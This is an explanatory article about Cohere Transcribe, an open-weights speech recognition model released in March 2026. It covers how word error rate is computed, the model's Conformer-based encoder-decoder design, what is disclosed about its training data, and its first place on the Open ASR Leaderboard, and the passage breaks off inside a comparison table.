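# Cohere Transcribe, the open speech recognition model released in March 2026

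## What Cohere released and how speech recognition is scored

Cohere Transcribe is an automatic speech recognition (ASR) model, which turns recorded speech into text. The Canadian company Cohere released it as a free download on 26 March 2026, under the full name cohere-transcribe-03-2026. The Decoder's article *Cohere releases open source model that tops speech recognition benchmarks* reported that it entered the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in first place with an average English word error rate of 5.42 percent, or roughly one mistake in every eighteen words. How well that rate predicts the model's accuracy on other recordings depends partly on what counts as an error. The name Transcribe on its own refers to the March model. Transcribe Arabic followed in July 2026, and Cohere announced Transcribe 2 in December.

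### The company and the model

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. Gomez had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. Cohere sells mainly to businesses and governments, many of them in regulated fields such as finance and health care. It describes itself as a "security-first" company and offers to run its software on a customer's own premises. Until 2026 its models handled text and, in a few cases, images. Cohere (2026) called Transcribe its first audio model.

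Transcribe has 2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Cohere trained it from scratch. It covers 14 languages that Cohere calls "enterprise-critical": English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Greek, Dutch, Polish, Arabic, Vietnamese, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This is a short list for the field. Whisper Large v3, OpenAI's widely used open model, covers 99 languages. Covering fewer languages may well help accuracy. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the paper that documents the ranking, reports that two NVIDIA speech models got worse at English when NVIDIA extended them to 25 languages.

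Cohere released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it, including commercially, on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notices. Cohere calls the release open source, though "open weights" is more exact, because the company published the trained parameters and the code to run them but described the training data only in outline. Asked about the data in a BetaKit Q&A, Cassie Cao, the product manager in charge of Cohere's multimodal work, said she "probably cannot comment too much on the data training part".

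Nobody outside Cohere can search the training data for the test recordings or closely related ones, though Cohere reports that it ran such a check itself. This hardly matters to someone who only wants transcripts, but it matters more to someone judging a benchmark score.

### Ways to get it and what it is for

The most direct way to use Transcribe is to download the weights from Hugging Face. With Cohere's instructions on the download page, a programmer can transcribe a file in a few lines of Python without having to send the recording to another machine. On its product page for Transcribe, *Accurate speech recognition, built for enterprise workloads*, Cohere recommends processing sensitive audio locally.

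People who don't want to run the model themselves can send files to Cohere's API, an interface that lets other programs use the model over the internet. Cohere (2026) made it available on the day of the release. Access is free, but Cohere limits how many requests a user may make and intends it for experiments. According to Cohere's *Audio Transcription* guide, each file can be at most 25 megabytes and must be in one of several common formats, including WAV, MP3 and FLAC. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second and two bytes a sample takes up 32,000 bytes a second, so 25 megabytes hold about 13 minutes, and a recording of a one-hour meeting must be compressed or split.

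For regular business use, Cohere offers Model Vault, a paid service that runs a dedicated copy of the model for one customer, with no rate limits. According to Cohere's documentation, the price depends on how many hours the customer keeps the copy running, with discounts for longer commitments, and not directly on the amount of audio.

Cohere proposes that companies use Transcribe to make recordings searchable, to transcribe meetings, calls and training material for auditing or analysis, and to start automated tasks with spoken commands. Cao told BetaKit that meeting transcription and note-taking are "definitely one of the target use cases". She also said that Cohere was working to bring the model into North, its platform for workplace AI agents, but gave no date. *Cohere Releases Cohere Transcribe*, an article in the trade magazine Speech Technology, also lists note-taking and speech analysis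 as intended uses.

Transcribe does not provide timestamps or diarization, which identifies who said what. A transcript of a six-person meeting therefore comes out as one run of text unless the user adds other software. Call-centre systems often store the customer on one stereo channel and the employee on the other, but the software that prepares audio for Transcribe averages the two channels into one. Users can keep the speakers apart by splitting the channels first and transcribing each one separately.

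BetaKit also described the model as generating text "in real time". The phrase fits the speed of processing better than live captioning, because Cohere's API works on finished files that users upload.

### From sound to text

A speech recogniser converts a sound recording into text. With Transcribe, the user must also state the language, because the model has no explicit step for detecting it.

A recording reaches the computer as a waveform, a list of numbers that trace changes in air pressure. Transcribe works with 16,000 of these numbers for each second of sound, and its software converts recordings made at other rates. Words are hard to pick out of such a list, so the software first computes a spectrogram, a grid that gives the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. A modern recogniser has to turn this whole grid into a sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and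 Language Processing*, count a 1920s toy called Radio Rex as the first machine to recognise speech. It responded to a single frequency, with a spring that released a celluloid dog when a sound had enough energy at 500 hertz.

Transcribe does this in two parts. The first, the encoder, converts the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) rather than text. Each vector describes a short stretch of sound in context, so the same vowel can yield different vectors depending on the sounds around it.

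The second part, the decoder, generates the transcript one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the decoder uses the encoder's vectors and the tokens already generated to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software normally adds the most probable token to the transcript and runs the decoder again, until the decoder produces a marker that ends the text.

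If someone says "room four", the audio alone cannot show whether to write "four" or "for", because they sound the same. The decoder also uses the text it has already written, and a number is likely to follow "room". Using earlier text lets a recogniser spell homophones correctly and transcribe mumbled syllables. But it can also lead the decoder to produce fluent words where the recording has little or no speech. Cohere warns that Transcribe does this with faint background noise.

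The encoder runs once over a stretch of audio, while the decoder runs once for every token, so Cohere put most of the parameters in the encoder, where they add less computation.

### Word error rate

Scoring a recogniser requires a recording and a reference transcript, the written text that the testers treat as the correct answer. Software compares the model's output with the reference and counts three kinds of mistake. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is a word with no counterpart in the reference. The word error rate (WER) is then

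WER = (S + D + I) / N

The top of the fraction adds up the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), and N is the length of the reference in words. Lower is better.

Take the reference "the meeting moved to Tuesday at ten in room four", which has 10 words, and suppose that a model returns "the meeting moved Tuesday at ten in a room for". Before counting anything, the scoring software has to line the two texts up:

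| Reference | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| the | the | |
| meeting | meeting | |
| moved | moved | |
| to | (nothing) | deletion |
| Tuesday | Tuesday | |
| at | at | |
| ten | ten | |
| in | in | |
| (nothing) | a | insertion |
| room | room | |
| four | for | substitution |

One deletion, one insertion and one substitution make three errors, and three divided by ten gives a WER of 30 percent.

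The software has to align the two texts because one missing word shifts every word after it. If it compared the texts position by position, it would find six mismatches here and report a 60 percent error rate, although most of those words are correct and only one place early. The standard procedure, which EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, calls dynamic string alignment, instead searches for the pairing of the two texts that needs the fewest corrections.

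Differences in spelling and formatting can also make WER misleading. If a second model returned "The meeting moved to Tuesday at 10, in room 4.", a person would call the transcript perfect. A program that compares the strings literally would count three substitutions, in "The", "10," and "4.", and again report 30 percent, the same score as for the faulty transcript. Testers therefore normalise both texts before comparing them. The Open ASR Leaderboard, as Srivastav and colleagues describe it, removes punctuation, capitalisation and fillers such as "um", writes numbers in one way and standardises spelling. The second model's score then falls to zero, while the first model's correctly stays at 30 percent. However, the leaderboard's WER does not measure punctuation or capitalisation, which Transcribe supplies by default and which readers of a meeting transcript would miss.

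The best-known weakness of WER is that it gives every word the same weight. In the example, losing "to" does no harm, while writing "for" instead of "four" leaves the reader without a room number, yet each mistake adds 10 points. Writing "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" would also have added 10 points, and people would have turned up on the wrong day. *The problem with word error rate*, published by Speechmatics, a company that sells transcription and competes on the same leaderboard, calls this equal weighting the most notable of the measure's many flaws. Speechmatics has an interest in how buyers compare products, but its criticism follows from the formula.

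WER can exceed 100 percent because nothing limits the number of insertions, so it isn't strictly the percentage of words a model gets wrong. If a speaker says only "thank you" and the model adds three words, WER is three divided by two, or 150 percent. If a recording contains no speech, N is zero and WER is undefined. A test set made up only of spoken sentences therefore cannot show how often a model invents words during silence. A correct word also counts as an error if the person who typed the reference misheard it.

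WER is still useful. It is easy to compute, anyone with the same recordings and the same normalisation can repeat the calculation, and a model at 5 percent is almost always better than a model at 15 percent on the same test. Small differences are harder to interpret. A tenth of a percentage point amounts to one word in a thousand, and WER counts that word the same whether it is an article or a surname. Srivastav and colleagues sort their own ranking by average WER, but they list among the common findings of earlier benchmarks that no single measure or set of recordings is enough.

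### Characters and speed

The character error rate (CER) is the same fraction as the WER, but counted in characters instead of words. Cohere uses it for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where spaces are either absent or an unreliable guide to where words end. A CER can't be compared with a WER, because a single wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong in the WER.

The real-time factor multiple (RTFx) measures speed as the length of the audio divided by the time the computer takes to transcribe it. A system that transcribes an hour of speech in 36 seconds has an RTFx of 100. The figure depends on the hardware and on how many recordings the computer handles at once, so it allows a fair comparison only between models run on the same setup. A Model Vault customer pays for each hour that the machine runs, so doubling the RTFx halves the price of transcribing an hour of speech if the customer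 can keep the machine busy.

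## How the model is built and trained

Transcribe is a large model with a conventional architecture. Cohere chose that architecture and spent most of its development time on the training data. Outsiders can check each layer of the architecture, but their only information about the data is Cohere's own short description.

### From a stereo file to 438 vectors

Suppose a user has a 35-second stereo recording of a meeting, sampled 44,100 times a second. The software averages the two channels and resamples the result to 16,000 samples a second, which leaves 560,000 numbers.

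The model processes at most 35 seconds of audio at a time. According to Hugging Face's *CohereAsr*, the documentation of the code that runs the model, the software splits longer recordings into pieces. It cuts at the quietest tenth of a second in the last five seconds before the limit, which makes the cut more likely to fall between words. The pieces don't overlap, and the model transcribes each one separately before the software joins the texts. The spelling of a surname in one piece therefore doesn't affect its spelling in the next.

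The software then computes a log-Mel spectrogram. It takes a window of 400 samples (25 milliseconds), measures the energy at each frequency, moves the window forward by 160 samples (10 milliseconds) and repeats. It groups the frequencies into 128 bands on the mel scale, which separates low pitches more finely than high ones, roughly as human hearing does. Finally, it takes the logarithm of each band's energy, which narrows the gap between loud sounds such as vowels and quiet ones such as "f". Each time step of the spectrogram is a frame of 128 numbers.

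Dividing the 35-second clip's 560,000 samples by 160 gives 3,500 frames, and the software adds one more at the edge, for a total of 3,501. The same calculation gives the 301 frames that KevinLi11 reports for a three-second clip in *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026 (LLM-ASR)*, an adaptation of the model for Huawei's Ascend chips.

The first layers of the encoder shorten this sequence by a factor of eight, which OpenVoiceOS, an open-source voice assistant project, confirms in *Cohere Transcribe 2B*, its conversion of the model. The serving program vLLM runs Transcribe with code called *cohere_asr*, which calculates the number of vectors by dividing the number of frames by eight and rounding up. This gives 438 vectors for this clip, one for every 80 milliseconds. At 150 words a minute, an average word lasts 400 milliseconds and so covers five vectors.

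Shortening the sequence greatly reduces the computation in the encoder's attention layers, which compare every vector with every vector. Halving the sequence's length cuts the number of comparisons to a quarter.

| Downsampling | Time per vector | Vectors in 35 seconds | Comparisons per attention pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 ms | 3,501 | 12.3 million |
| 4 times | 40 ms | 876 | 767,000 |
| 8 times | 80 ms | 438 | 192,000 |

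Transcribe, shown in the last row, needs a quarter as many comparisons as a model that downsamples by four, and about one sixty-fourth as many as the raw frames would require. Total computation falls by less, because the encoder also contains layers whose computation grows only in proportion to the sequence length.

### The Conformer block

After the downsampling, the vectors pass through 48 blocks with the same structure, each working on vectors of 1,280 numbers. *Conformer* (Gulati, Qin and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Google, introduced this structure by combining two kinds of neural network that researchers had mostly used separately for speech. Each block has a layer from transformers, which are good at relating distant parts of a sequence, and one from convolutional networks, which are good at local patterns.

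The attention layer deals with distant context. From each vector it computes three others, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with matrices that the model learned in training. It then calculates

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole clip and d is the length of one query. The product QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. Softmax turns the scores for one query into weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. A vector from the end of the clip can thus draw on sounds from its beginning, for example on how the same speaker pronounced a similar vowel 20 seconds earlier. The formula by itself takes no account of order, so the encoder adds information about how far apart two vectors lie.

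The convolution layer combines information from neighboring vectors. It slides a small filter along the sequence, applying the same weights at every position. This suits speech, where a "t" is a brief silence followed by a burst of noise whether it comes at the start of the clip or the end. The filter needs few weights because it processes each of the 1,280 numbers in a vector separately. With a filter nine vectors wide, that takes 9 × 1,280 = 11,520 weights. A convolution that mixed all the numbers at once would need 9 × 1,280 × 1,280, or nearly 15 million. Small layers before and after the filter do the mixing.

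The rest of the block consists of fully connected layers and residual connections. The fully connected layers process each vector separately and hold much of the block's capacity. The residual connections add a layer's input to its output so that information from early layers carries through all 48 blocks.

### What Fast Conformer changed

Cohere says its encoder is based on a faster version of this design, which Rekesh, Koluguri and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fast Conformer with Linearly Scalable Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition*. They kept the Conformer block and redesigned the downsampling layers in front of it. The original Conformer downsampled by four, and in one common size its downsampling layers alone took more than 20 percent of the computing time.

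The NVIDIA team made four successive changes to a Conformer with a 115-million-parameter encoder and measured speed and accuracy after each. The original encoder processed 169 clips a second. Downsampling by a factor of eight at the start raised this to 303, by far the largest gain. Using convolutions that need less computation in the downsampling layers raised it to 344, and using fewer filters in those layers raised it to 397. Narrowing the filters in the Conformer blocks from 31 vectors to nine brought the speed to 467 clips a second, 2.8 times the original. Over the four changes, the WER on the harder LibriSpeech test, a set of recorded audiobooks, fell from 5.19 to 4.99 percent.

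There is reason to doubt that discarding time resolution improves accuracy, and the gain did not appear in every test. Rekesh and colleagues trained both designs on 25,000 hours of speech and compared them with two kinds of decoder on four test sets. Fast Conformer was more accurate in six of the eight comparisons and less accurate in two, and all the differences were under half a point. It seems fair to call the two designs equally accurate and Fast Conformer faster.

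Earlier designs downsampled only by four, partly because of CTC, a training method that requires the encoder to produce at least as many vectors as the transcript has tokens. English at 150 words a minute comes to more than 12 characters a second, and a model that downsamples by eight produces 12.5 vectors a second, so a CTC model that writes single characters can run out of vectors. Rekesh and colleagues avoided this by using tokens longer than a character. Transcribe's type of decoder doesn't have the restriction, because it can take as many steps as the text needs.

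Transcribe's encoder has about 1.9 billion parameters. The largest Fast Conformer in that work had 1.1 billion in total, with 42 blocks operating on vectors of 1,024 numbers.

### From vectors to text

The decoder starts from a prompt, a short sequence of special tokens that specify the language and whether the text should have punctuation. OpenVoiceOS found that this prompt is identical, token for token, to the one used by Canary, an NVIDIA speech model from 2024.

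The decoder produces each new token by passing vectors of 1,024 numbers through eight transformer layers. Each layer applies attention to the tokens so far, then cross-attention, which links the text to the sound. Cross-attention uses the formula above, except that the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the 438 encoder vectors. When the decoder is about to write "four" in "room four", most of the weight should fall on the few vectors that cover that word. The final layer gives a probability for each of the 16,384 tokens in the vocabulary.

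The encoder can process all 438 vectors in parallel, but the decoder must run one step at a time because each step depends on the previous token.

### Why nearly all the parameters are in the encoder

Cohere puts more than 90 percent of the model's parameters in the encoder. The file sizes from OpenVoiceOS are consistent with this. At four bytes per parameter, the 7.59-gigabyte encoder has about 1.9 billion parameters and the 676-megabyte decoder has about 169 million, which puts about 92 percent in the encoder.

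The reason is the time those sequential steps take. *Aligner-Encoders* (2025) reports timings for a much smaller model of the same type, with a 100-million-parameter encoder, on 11.5-second clips. Encoding took 32 milliseconds and each decoder step took 8.5 milliseconds, so decoding a 100-token transcript took 850 milliseconds, 27 times as long as encoding. The test somewhat overstates the problem for a model that simply picks the most probable token at each step, because the decoder was tracking six candidate transcripts at once, and reordering them took 3.5 of the 8.5 milliseconds. Without the reordering, each step would take 5 milliseconds, and decoding would still take 16 times as long as encoding.

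Cohere cites three precedents for shrinking the decoder. One is *Distil-Whisper* (2023), a smaller copy of OpenAI's Whisper trained on transcripts the full model produced. It was 49 percent smaller and 5.8 times faster than the original, and its WER stayed within one percentage point of the original's on short recordings unlike its training data. Another is OpenAI's Whisper large-v3-turbo, which has fewer decoder layers than Whisper Large v3.

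The third comes closest to Transcribe, because it moves parameters to the encoder instead of just removing them. Żelasko, Dhawan and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Inference Efficiency of Encoder-Decoder Speech Models*, started from Canary-1B, in which the decoder held about 40 percent of the parameters, and measured the speed of three versions on the same graphics card:

| Version | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Parameters | RTFx |
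|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary-1B | 24 | 24 | 1,018 million | 345 |
| With a small decoder | 24 | 4 | 680 million | 1,097 |
| With a small decoder and a larger encoder | 32 | 4 | 882 million | 992 |

Removing 20 of Canary's decoder layers made it more than three times as fast, and adding eight encoder layers then reduced that speed by only a tenth. The smaller decoder by itself lowered accuracy, mainly in translation, which Canary does in addition to transcription. The larger encoder made up for this loss. Trained with similar computing resources, the final version had a WER of 6.5 percent on the Open ASR Leaderboard, compared with 6.51 percent for the original design.

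This is good evidence for Cohere's choice, though it comes from models half the size of Transcribe and in four languages instead of 14. Żelasko and colleagues also found that the version with the small decoder became unstable when trained on some poor machine-made examples that had caused the original no visible trouble. They suggest that a small decoder may tolerate wrong labels less well, which would make clean data more important for Cohere's architecture.

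### The alternative: a language model that takes in sound

Several of Transcribe's rivals have the opposite proportions. Their developers take a finished text model, add an audio encoder, and train a small projector to convert the encoder's vectors into a form the text model can use. Cohere cites Qwen3-ASR and IBM's Granite Speech as examples and argues that this approach makes a model cheaper to train but slower and more expensive to run.

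The larger Qwen3-ASR model combines an audio encoder of 300 million parameters with a language model of 1.7 billion, according to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) by Alibaba's Qwen team. Its encoder produces 12.5 vectors per second of audio, the same rate as Transcribe's. But for every token of text, Qwen3-ASR runs a network about ten times as large as Transcribe's decoder.

*X-AuT* (2026) reports timings for another speech language model that support the concern about speed. On an NVIDIA H800, the encoder took 88 of the total 1,672 milliseconds. Removing four of the encoder's 18 layers shortened the whole process by only 2.6 percent. To make a model of this kind faster, a developer has to change the language model.

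IBM's experience supports the claim about cheaper training, but the claim holds only for a developer that already has the parts. *Granite-speech* (2025), which covers an earlier generation of models than the one Cohere names, describes models trained for speech only on publicly available collections. In English, they beat several competitors trained on orders of magnitude more proprietary data. IBM left the language model's own weights unchanged and trained LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that are active only when the input is speech. The Qwen team trained its encoder on about 40 million hours of speech with machine-made transcripts, 80 times the amount of audio that Cohere reports. It then trained the models on 3 trillion tokens of sound, images and text before the final training for transcription. A company can spread that cost over many products. Cohere has its own text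 models, but it built Transcribe separately.

The Qwen team argues that the language model's general knowledge helps with names, noisy recordings and long passages. Qwen3-ASR also identifies the language by itself, and users can supply background text, such as a list of unusual terms, to guide the transcript. With Transcribe, the user has to state the language. For a company with a large archive of recordings in one known language, that is a minor inconvenience in exchange for a much lighter decoder.

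### The training objective

Cohere trained the model from scratch with a cross-entropy loss on the output tokens. For one clip the usual form of this loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X)

where X is the audio, yₜ is token number t of the reference transcript, T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. In words: at each position, look up the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, take the negative logarithm, and average. If the model gives "four" a probability of 0.9 after "room", that position contributes 0.11 to the sum. At 0.5 it contributes 0.69, and at 0.1 it contributes 2.3. Training adjusts the parameters of encoder and decoder together, in small steps that lower the loss.

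The loss measures only how well the model predicts the transcript that comes with each clip, even where that transcript differs from what the speaker said. If the transcribers left out every "um" or misspelled a name, the model learns to do the same.

Cohere trained Transcribe from scratch, which was the harder route. Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues (2024) found in *Less is More* that Canary trained faster and performed better when they started with an encoder that could already recognise speech. Rekesh and colleagues first trained their largest encoder on audio without transcripts to keep the process stable. Cohere says it paid particular attention to "the optimization regime", among other fundamentals, but does not describe it.

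### Half a million hours of speech

The main training set was 500,000 hours of curated audio with transcripts. That is more than the roughly 86,000 hours used to train Canary, but less than the 680,000 hours OpenAI used for the first Whisper. A later version of Whisper was trained on 5 million hours, 4 million of them transcribed by an earlier version.

Cohere then ran rounds of error analysis and added synthetic data in response. It does not specify how much it added or what kind, which could be artificial voices reading chosen texts or real recordings with machine-written transcripts. It also filtered parts of the collection with an internal cleaning pipeline. Such a pipeline can include simple filters like one from NVIDIA's work, where Żelasko and colleagues discarded clips with more than 25 tokens of text per second of sound because a transcript that dense is often faulty.

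The last step Cohere mentions is an "audio decontamination" check for overlap between training and test data. The check is meant to keep test recordings out of the training set, where the model could learn their transcripts. Cohere describes it in one clause and does not say which test sets it checked, how it matched recordings, or how many matches it found.

Even a perfect check of this kind would not remove training recordings that merely resemble the test recordings. Cohere gives Multilingual LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, as an example of its training data, and it also uses the collection's test portion to evaluate languages other than English. This is normal practice, and the two portions are separate. But both contain the same type of reading, transcribed under the same conventions, so a good score on this test is weaker evidence of how well the model transcribes other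 kinds of speech, such as phone calls.

### Vocabulary, noise and punctuation

Cohere built the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. The method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text into a new symbol, until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as one token and rare ones as several. A larger vocabulary reduces the number of decoder steps, because each token covers more text, but it also uses more of a small decoder's parameters. At 1,024 numbers per token, one table of 16,384 tokens needs 16.8 million parameters, a tenth of Transcribe's decoder.

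All 14 languages share these tokens, and written Chinese alone uses thousands of characters, so some characters have no token of their own. The decoder writes each of these as the bytes that represent it in a computer file, typically three for a Chinese character. This method, called byte fallback, lets the model produce any character, though a rare one takes more steps.

To prepare the model for poor recordings, Cohere mixed background noise without speech into the training clips, at signal-to-noise ratios between 0 and 30 decibels. The ratio compares the power of the speech with that of the noise:

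SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, the speech has 1,000 times the power of the noise, as in a quiet office. At 0 decibels the two are equally strong, and the range includes no noise louder than the speaker. The added noise contained no speech, so this step did not imitate background conversation. Puvvada and colleagues also trained Canary on about 300 hours of recordings with nobody speaking, which made it invent text less often. Cohere doesn't mention doing anything similar.

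The punctuation switch lets developers train the model on transcripts both with and without punctuation. Many speech collections, including Multilingual LibriSpeech, have transcripts in plain lower case without commas or full stops. If a developer mixes these with punctuated transcripts without labelling them, the model can't predict from the sound which style a transcript will follow, and its output may mix the two. Discarding the unpunctuated clips would have lost NVIDIA about 40 percent of the training data for Canary, since only 47,800 of the 81,500 hours had punctuation and capital letters.

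Some training transcripts have punctuation and capitals and others don't, so Cohere adopted Canary's solution, a token in the prompt that specifies which style the decoder should use. During training, the token matches each clip's transcript. The model can therefore still learn which words go with which sounds from the unpunctuated clips, while learning where commas and capitals belong from the punctuated ones. After training, users who prefer plain lower-case text can switch punctuation off.

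### Open source or open weights

Cohere's account leaves out most of what another team would need to repeat the work:

- the sources of the audio and transcripts, apart from the one example, and the number of hours per language
- the method of balancing the mix, which Cohere calls proprietary
- the cleaning pipeline and its rules
- the type and amount of synthetic data
- the number of processors, the length of the training and its settings

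Puvvada and colleagues disclose more about how Canary was trained than Cohere does about Transcribe. They list Canary's public datasets with the hours in each language, and report that training took under 48 hours on 128 A100 processors. They also give the rule for balancing languages, which samples each one with a probability proportional to (n/N)^0.5, where n is its hours of data and N is the total. Canary had 63,400 hours of English and 6,100 of German. The rule reduces this ratio from about ten to one to about three to one in training. Cohere also had to decide how to balance its 14 languages, and that decision affects how well Transcribe handles Greek or Vietnamese. Canary is still only partly reproducible, because 50,000 of its hours came from NVIDIA's in-house collection.

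Cohere calls Transcribe an "open source research release" in its documentation. The name is arguably fair, since people can run and change the model under the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence. OpenVoiceOS has already converted the model to run in existing software for Canary, without changing that software, and anyone may train the weights further on their own recordings.

For ordinary software, though, the source is the form in which programmers write and change the program. The closest equivalent for a trained model is the data and the training code, and the weights are more like the finished program. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Cohere's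 few paragraphs fall well short of that, so "open weights" is the better name. Someone who wants to transcribe recordings on their own computer will hardly notice the difference. A researcher who wants to find out why the model does well on a particular test can examine the network layer by layer, but cannot remove a dataset from the training data and retrain the model.

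## The first place on the Open ASR Leaderboard

Transcribe's score of 5.42 percent is its average word error rate on eight English tests, and the model in second place was 0.05 points behind. The tests use very different kinds of speech. Transcribe had a large advantage on one of them, a set of recorded meetings. Without that test, it would have come fourth among the models Cohere compared.

### How the leaderboard works

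Hugging Face launched the leaderboard in September 2023 and maintains it with outside help, much of it from NVIDIA. The paper by Srivastav and colleagues has nine authors, three of whom work for NVIDIA. NVIDIA also had 18 of the 86 models on the list in late March 2026, more than any other organisation. It therefore helps maintain a benchmark on which it competes, which is a reason for some caution, but the evaluation code is public, and NVIDIA's best model was only fourth when Transcribe arrived.

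There are separate rankings for short English clips, for longer English recordings and for five other European languages. Transcribe's first place is in the ranking for short English clips, which uses eight test sets:

| Test set | Recordings | Hours | Reference keeps disfluencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Meetings | 9 | Yes |
| Earnings22 | Company earnings calls | 5 | Yes |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | 40 | Yes |
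| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 5.4 | No |
| LibriSpeech other | Noisier audiobooks | 5.1 | No |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | 100 | No |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 3 | Yes |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 5 | No |

Disfluencies are repeated words, false starts and fillers such as "um". The team cuts the recordings into clips of at most 30 seconds, with a few exceptions. Transcribe can process 35 seconds at once, so this ranking rarely tests how well its software splits a long recording and joins the pieces.

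Before counting errors, the scoring software normalises the model's transcript and the reference transcript with a program that closely follows the one OpenAI wrote for Whisper. The program removes punctuation and capitalisation. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that it also converts British spellings to American ones, so a model can write either "colour" or "color" without being marked wrong.

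The normaliser doesn't standardise repeated words. If a speaker says "we we should wait", a reference that keeps disfluencies has "we" twice, and a tidied one has it once. A model makes one error if it keeps the repetition when the reference doesn't, or drops it when the reference keeps it. Srivastav and colleagues suggest that future versions might treat verbatim transcription as a separate task.

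A developer enters a model by opening a pull request, which is a proposed change to the leaderboard's code on GitHub. The request contains a script that runs the model on a test set, a second script that repeats this for all the sets, and the developer's own results. The Hugging Face team runs the scripts on its own hardware before updating the ranking. By late March 2026, the team had accepted 29 requests, which added 56 models.

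This procedure makes it hard to enter an invented score, but it can't show what a model was trained on. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that no model has trained on the test recordings. One safeguard is the number of test sets, since a suspiciously good score on a single set would stand out. Another is TED-LIUM's licence, which forbids commercial use and so should discourage companies from training on it. Transcribe's error rate on TED-LIUM was 2.49 percent, close to the best score of 2.28 among the models Cohere compared. That is mildly reassuring, though a company could collect TED talks from elsewhere on the internet.

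### The scores of 26 March 2026

Cohere published these scores on the day of the release. All the figures are word error rates in percent.

| Test set | Cohere Transcribe | Zoom Scribe v1 | IBM Granite 4.0 1B Speech | NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Kyutai STT 2.6B | OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | 8.15 | 10.03 | 8.44 | 10.19 | 10.56 | 11.86 | 12.17 | 15.95 | 17.07 |
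| Earnings22 | 10.84 | 9.53 | 8.48 | 10.45 | 10.25 | 9.43 | 10.99 | 11.29 | 11.84 |
| GigaSpeech | 9.33 | 9.61 | 10.14 | 9.43 | 8.74 | 9.11 | 9.81 | 10.02 | 10.38 |
| LibriSpeech clean | 1.25 | 1.63 | 1.42 | 1.61 | 1.63 | 1.54 | 1.70 | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| LibriSpeech other | 2.37 | 2.81 | 2.85 | 3.10 | 3.40 | 2.83 | 4.32 | 3.91 | 5.52 |
| SPGISpeech | 3.08 | 1.59 | 3.89 | 1.90 | 2.84 | 2.68 | 2.03 | 2.94 | 2.42 |
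| TED-LIUM | 2.49 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 2.71 | 2.28 | 2.37 | 3.35 | 3.86 | 3.79 |
| VoxPopuli | 5.87 | 5.37 | 5.84 | 5.66 | 6.35 | 6.80 | 6.79 | 9.54 | 8.34 |
| Average | 5.42 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.63 | 5.76 | 5.83 | 6.40 | 7.44 | 7.68 |

Transcribe's scores on the eight test sets add up to 43.38, for an average of 5.42. This is a macro-average, meaning each set counts equally whatever its size. One wrong word in the three hours of TED-LIUM moves the average about as much as 33 wrong words in the 100 hours of SPGISpeech.

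The 5.42 percent figure is Transcribe's average word error rate on eight English test sets. Write-ups of the release have sometimes wrongly presented it as the model's error rate across all 14 languages, or as its score on LibriSpeech. An average over the 14 languages would have to mix word and character error rates. LibriSpeech supplies two of the eight scores, and at 1.25 and 2.37 percent they are Transcribe's lowest, so quoting 5.42 percent as a LibriSpeech result makes the model look much worse at audiobooks than it is.

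Transcribe ranked first among the nine models in the table on AMI and both LibriSpeech sets. It was third on GigaSpeech and TED-LIUM, fourth on VoxPopuli and sixth on Earnings22. It was eighth on SPGISpeech, behind Whisper Large v3, which OpenAI released in 2023. Cohere chose the models in the table and left out IBM's Granite Speech 3.3 8B, which had the same 5.76 average as Qwen3-ASR.

Transcribe and Granite 4.0 1B have the two lowest error rates on AMI and the two highest on SPGISpeech. The reference transcripts may explain part of this. AMI's keep repeated words and SPGISpeech's don't, so a model that transcribes every repetition would score better on AMI than on SPGISpeech. Training data could also play a role. Most of SPGISpeech's 5,000 hours are meant for training, and a model trained on them would pick up its transcription conventions. Cohere doesn't say whether it trained Transcribe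 on SPGISpeech.

Transcribe's lead over Zoom Scribe v1 is 5 errors in 10,000 words, a gap that chance alone could produce. If people speak 150 words a minute and errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between two models' averages is about 0.05 percentage points, as large as the gap itself. This estimate is crude because errors come in clusters, which raises the standard error, and all the models transcribe the same clips, which lowers it. It seems safest to treat the two models as tied.

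### How much rests on the meeting recordings

Test sets with equal weight in an average can still affect the ranking by different amounts. On clean LibriSpeech, only 0.83 points separate the best of the nine models from the worst. On AMI the difference is 8.92 points, more than twice as large as on any other set, so AMI affects the differences between the models' averages the most.

Transcribe beat Zoom's model by 1.88 points on AMI, which is worth 0.235 points in the average, or more than four times its final lead. Over the other seven sets together, Zoom's model did better. Leaving AMI out changes the order of the top six:

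| Model | Average of all eight sets | Average without AMI |
|---|---|---|
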